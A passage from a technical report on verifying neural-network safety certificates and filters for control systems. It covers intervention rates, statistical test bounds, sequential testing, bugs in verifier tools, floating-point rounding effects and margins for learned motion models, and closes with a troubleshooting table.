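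In the racing car experiment of Clement and colleagues, the backup controller steers towards the middle of the free corridor when the filter overrides the planned steering. If the car is already outside the certificate's accepted region when the filter has to choose an action, it brakes. This can happen because the simulation includes a steering delay and disturbances that the proof does not cover.

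The intervention rate averaged 58.2% over the five simulated runs but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. None of the runs had a collision, but five runs are too few to establish that the collision rate is low. Even if the true rate were 45% per run, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in five runs.

The certificates for this task miss about 38% of the states that the backup controller can handle, so some of the interventions were probably unnecessary. Others would have been needed even with a perfect certificate, because the car crashed in every run that used the planned steering alone. Replaying each intervention in simulation could separate the two kinds. The car would take the planned action once and then hand control to the backup controller. If the car stays safe, the filter rejected a safe state.

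A filter does not have to slow a machine down much. Feng and colleagues tested theirs on a similar simulated car, in 30 runs that started inside the accepted region. Without the filter, the car left the track in every run, after 36 metres on average. With it, the car had no collisions and averaged 187 metres in 25 seconds, or about 7.5 metres per second, close to the model's top speed of 8. Their filter blends the planned action with a safe one instead of switching abruptly to a backup controller, which may have helped the car maintain its speed.

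Too much caution can also stop a robot from completing its task. Marzari and colleagues found that policies trained under strict safety limits tend to keep a robot still, since this rarely causes collisions. In their simulated boat task, the policies trained for safety had fewer collisions than an unconstrained one but also reached their goals less often. The boat sometimes got stuck with no visible obstacle nearby. Adding the safety layer eliminated the collisions and raised the success rate, partly by helping the boat move again.

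## Checking the retrained network before use

A proof applies only to the exact weights the verifier checked. Further retraining, even when meant only to recover lost safe states, can break a property proved in an earlier round, including in regions far from the new training points.

In the two-neuron ReLU example with the constant 1.2, the output is −0.2 on the whole right half, so the property f(x) ≤ 0 holds there. Suppose retraining has to raise the output at x = −0.5 and does so by increasing the weight on the first neuron from 1 to 1.3. The output at −0.5 goes from −0.7 to −0.55, which is harmless. But on the right half the network now computes

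1.3(x + 1) − x − 1.2 = 0.3x + 0.1

which is positive everywhere, so the property fails at every point there.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *SoundnessBench* when training networks for testing verifiers. Training on new inputs often made the networks fail on inputs from earlier epochs, so the researchers also kept training on the inputs from the latest 300 epochs.

The last verification has to cover the whole state space with the final weights. The verifier can start from the boxes of an earlier run, but it has to recompute every bound. For a classifier, it has to recheck every region with a known label. Engineers also need a new proof if they later round the weights to fewer bits or change the controller.

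A search that finds no failures cannot replace this step. On Robot Arm, the algorithm of Clement and colleagues called the verifier seven times per run on average, each time after its search had found no failures. At most one call per run can have ended in a proof, so the verifier could not prove the certificate in about six calls per run.

### What a clean test shows

A proof does not measure missed safe states, and many classifiers have no proof, so the next check is to measure both errors on fresh states. A state is fresh if it was not used to train the network, choose the threshold or decide when to stop.

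Suppose the network makes no false acceptances on n independent states. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 states, the bound is about 0.03% of all states. If only 500 of them were unsafe, the network might still accept up to about 0.6% of unsafe states (3/500), or one in 170.

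To reduce that bound to 0.1%, the network must classify about 3,000 unsafe states without a mistake. If 5% of all states are unsafe, engineers would have to label about 60,000 random states to find that many. Phan and colleagues find unsafe states with less work by reversing the equations of motion and simulating from random states in the forbidden region. Any state the simulation reaches outside that region can lead back into it when time runs forwards. These states are not a uniform sample of the unsafe ones, so a bound computed from them applies only to states drawn the same way.

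If the test finds errors, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact confidence interval for the true error rate. For example, the powertrain network still made 15 false acceptances in 10,000 states after retraining, so the 95% confidence interval for its true false-acceptance rate is 0.08% to 0.25%.

Testing after every round is useful for monitoring, but it makes a clean final result weaker evidence. A network with a true false acceptance rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of a clean result, meaning no false acceptances, on 10,000 states. Suppose engineers retrain for up to 20 rounds, test on 10,000 new states each time and stop at the first clean result. The network has a 64% chance of passing at some point even if retraining never improves it. Testing once on a separate set, after retraining ends, avoids this problem.

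When measuring missed safe states, variation between training runs can matter more than sampling error. Clement and colleagues' 100,000 test states are enough to measure one certificate's true feasible rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but on their racing car task the rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. An average over similar networks could therefore be far off, so the rate has to be measured on the network that will be used.

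### Testing the states the machine will visit

A network's error rate depends on where the test states come from. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of the states in a strip along the boundary and none elsewhere. If the strip fills 10% of the state space, a test on uniformly sampled states would give an error rate of 0.2%. In use, the rate would be 0.02% on a machine that spends 1% of its time in the strip and 0.8% on one that spends 40% of its time there.

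To get a more realistic test set, Phan and colleagues pick random states from the region where the system normally starts. They follow random paths from these states for longer than the time horizon, record how often the paths visit each part of the state space, and draw test states in the same proportions. On this test, the powertrain network did better than on uniform states, and the cruise control network did worse. The networks also had different training data in the two tests, so the test states may not explain the whole difference.

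A realistic test has to include the safety filter, because the filter can change which states the machine visits. If the planned actions keep pushing the machine towards the edge of the accepted region, it may spend much of its time where the network is least reliable.

States from the same run are not independent, which affects the bound. If 10,000 states come from 20 runs, they may contain little more information than 20 independent observations. Taking one random state from each of many runs avoids this.

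### Letting the results decide the sample size

The sequential probability ratio test checks after each new state whether the evidence is strong enough to stop, so the number of samples is not fixed in advance. Phan and colleagues used it to test whether false acceptances make up at most 0.2% of all states. No test can separate 0.2% from 0.2001% in a reasonable time, so they left a gap around the threshold and compared a good rate of 0.1% with a bad rate of 0.3%.

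After m states with k false acceptances, the test computes how much more likely this result is under the bad rate than under the good one:

R = (0.003 / 0.001)ᵏ · (0.997 / 0.999)^(m − k)

The test's strength is the pair of error probabilities it allows, here 1% for failing a good network and 1% for passing a bad one. With these values, the network passes once R falls to 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101 and fails once R rises to 0.99/0.01 = 99. Otherwise the test draws another state.

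Each correct verdict multiplies R by about 0.998, so a network without false acceptances passes after 2,293 states. Each false acceptance triples R, so the network needs about 550 more states to pass. A network would fail if it made five false acceptances within roughly the first 450 states.

A second test, with the same strength and gap, checked whether accuracy was at least 99.7%. It compared total error rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, so each error doubles R and adds about 350 states to the number needed to pass. The table shows how many states the main networks, which use sigmoid neurons, needed. Phan and colleagues report only the sample counts, but the formula gives the number of errors each network must have made.

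| System | States for the accuracy test | Errors | States for the false acceptance test | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 5,800 | 10 | 2,900 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 2,300 | 0 | 2,300 | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 4,400 | 6 | 2,300 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 3,000 | 2 | 2,300 | 0 |

Phan and colleagues ran both tests on six kinds of classifier, and only the sigmoid networks passed on all four systems. The researchers left out the powertrain and the helicopter, whose networks were clearly not accurate enough with 20,000 training states. Poor classifiers often failed quickly. For example, a support vector machine for the quadcopter failed the accuracy test after 200 states. Only three of the 48 tests needed more than 10,000 states.

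A network that passes may still have a true false-acceptance rate above the 0.2% threshold. The test limits the chance of passing a bad network to 1% only when the true rate is 0.3% or more, and between 0.1% and 0.3% the network may pass or fail. Half of the test states were unsafe, so 0.3% of all states corresponds to 0.6% of the unsafe ones. The tests also came before any retraining on false acceptances, and a retrained network needs a new test. If a project requires a threshold ten times lower and a range ten times narrower, even a network with no false acceptances needs about 23,000 test states to pass.

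### Bugs in the verifier

Even a verifier with a sound method can return false proofs if its code has a bug. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by planting counterexamples in 26 small image-style classifiers. They trained each network to misclassify chosen points by a small margin and to classify the points around them correctly. They ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 counterexamples that the attacks missed. In the two networks they examined, these counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input.

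Three verifiers returned false proofs for networks with planted counterexamples. Depending on the settings, α,β-CROWN returned 7 or 10 and NeuralSAT returned 4 or 10. Marabou's 2023 version returned 29, including 19 on transformer networks. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version returned none, but neither supports those transformer networks.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced their false proofs because both compute bounds with a shared library that handled one type of averaging layer incorrectly. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

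No verifier gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, which are closest to most of the certificates in this report. That is reassuring, but the sample contains only four such networks.

Running a second verifier is a good precaution if the two tools do not share the code that computes the bounds. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN do share this code, so both could make the same mistake. Engineers can also plant a failure in a copy of the network and confirm that the verifier does not return a proof.

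A proof that a separate program can check is a stronger safeguard, but only some verifiers produce one. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the annual competition. In one table, they list 437 results from the tool SobolBox as incorrect or missing a counterexample.

### Rounding on the deployed hardware

Most network verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but hardware rounds after every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may also change the order from one run to the next.

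Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a proof for the exact network may not hold for the deployed one. They built networks whose behavior depends on the precision or order of the calculations, and none of the verifiers they tested caught all of them. Ordinary retraining is very unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so the result matters most if someone else supplied the network and might have tampered with it.

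In ordinary networks, the effect of rounding is usually small. Manino and colleagues translated competition problems into C code and checked whether the known counterexamples still worked. In 2 of 208 cases, none of them did. They could not check the more worrying case, in which a network is safe in exact arithmetic but unsafe in C.

Verifying the C code directly would cover rounding, but current tools can seldom do it. On 296 problems with control networks, such as one that balances a pole on a cart, only one of eight software verifiers returned any verdicts, and it decided 80. On the full set of 912 problems, ESBMC, one of the more reliable tools, went from ten wrong verdicts in its 2025 version to none in its 2026 version, but the number it solved correctly fell from 231 to 114.

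Szász and colleagues suggest computing the bounds with the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network. This requires hardware that always performs the operations in the same order. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. The 2026 paper *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* is about proofs that cover floating-point hardware.

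A certificate can also include a margin for rounding. If the deployed V never differs from the exact V by more than ε, these two conditions are sufficient:

V(x) ≤ ε ⇒ h(x) ≤ 0

V(x) ≤ ε ⇒ V(f(x)) ≤ −ε

For a small network, ε might be around 0.00001. A margin this small should exclude very few safe states unless V is nearly flat at the boundary or the system moves along the boundary instead of inwards.

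### Learned models of the motion

The proof may also apply to the wrong equations of motion. Clement and colleagues follow Yang and colleagues in training a neural network f̂ to approximate the true motion f, because their verifier requires a ReLU network. Their safety guarantee assumes that f̂ equals f at every accepted state, which is rarely true of a trained network. The filter checks planned actions with the true equations, so an error in f̂ matters only when the backup controller takes over.

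They suggest a margin here too. Suppose f̂ is never wrong by more than e, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. The value at the true next state is then at most L · e higher than at the predicted one, so the verifier has to prove

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(f̂(x)) ≤ −L · e

With e = 0.002 and L = 5, the margin is 0.01. A less accurate model needs a larger margin, which usually means more missed safe states. The safety measure h is also a trained network in this method, so constraint satisfaction needs its own margin.

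The error may be larger between randomly sampled states than at any of them, so the largest sampled error is not a safe value for e. In low dimensions, engineers can measure the error on a fine grid and add an allowance for the gaps between points. If f and f̂ each change by at most 1 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.0005 of a grid point, the allowance is 0.001. On a domain 2 units wide in each direction, such a grid has about 4 million points in two dimensions but over 10¹⁹ in six. Systems with more dimensions therefore need a certified bound on the error.

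Even the equations that f̂ approximates are simplified. For the racing car, they assume that the car points nearly along its path and that the corridor has a constant width. Clement and colleagues also drove a physical car on a track they had not used before, once without obstacles and once with six, and report no safety violations. A few runs are not enough to show that failures are rare, but engineers can use them to detect a bad model by comparing the measured state with the predicted one at every step. Any difference larger than e shows that the margin is too small.

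### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances stay constant over many rounds | The network is too small, the learning rate is too low, or some labels are wrong | Train a larger network on the same points and relabel a few of them with a slower oracle |
| The accepted region keeps shrinking | The loss does not reward acceptance, or the new points are all unsafe | Return to an earlier network and add confirmed safe states near the boundary |
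| The verifier times out more often after retraining | The boundary has become steeper or more complicated, or the accepted region has grown | Measure the region first, then try tighter bounds or a penalty for complicated boundaries |
| The falsifier finds nothing but the verifier still refutes the property | The search is too local, or the remaining failures are tiny | Confirm the counterexample by evaluation, then search around it and from many new starting points |
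| One verifier returns a proof and another a counterexample | One tool has a bug, or the violation is within rounding error | Evaluate the counterexample on the deployed hardware |
| Uniform tests are clean but the machine makes errors in use | The machine visits difficult states more often than the test did, or the model of its motion is wrong | Test on recorded states and compare predicted with measured motion |
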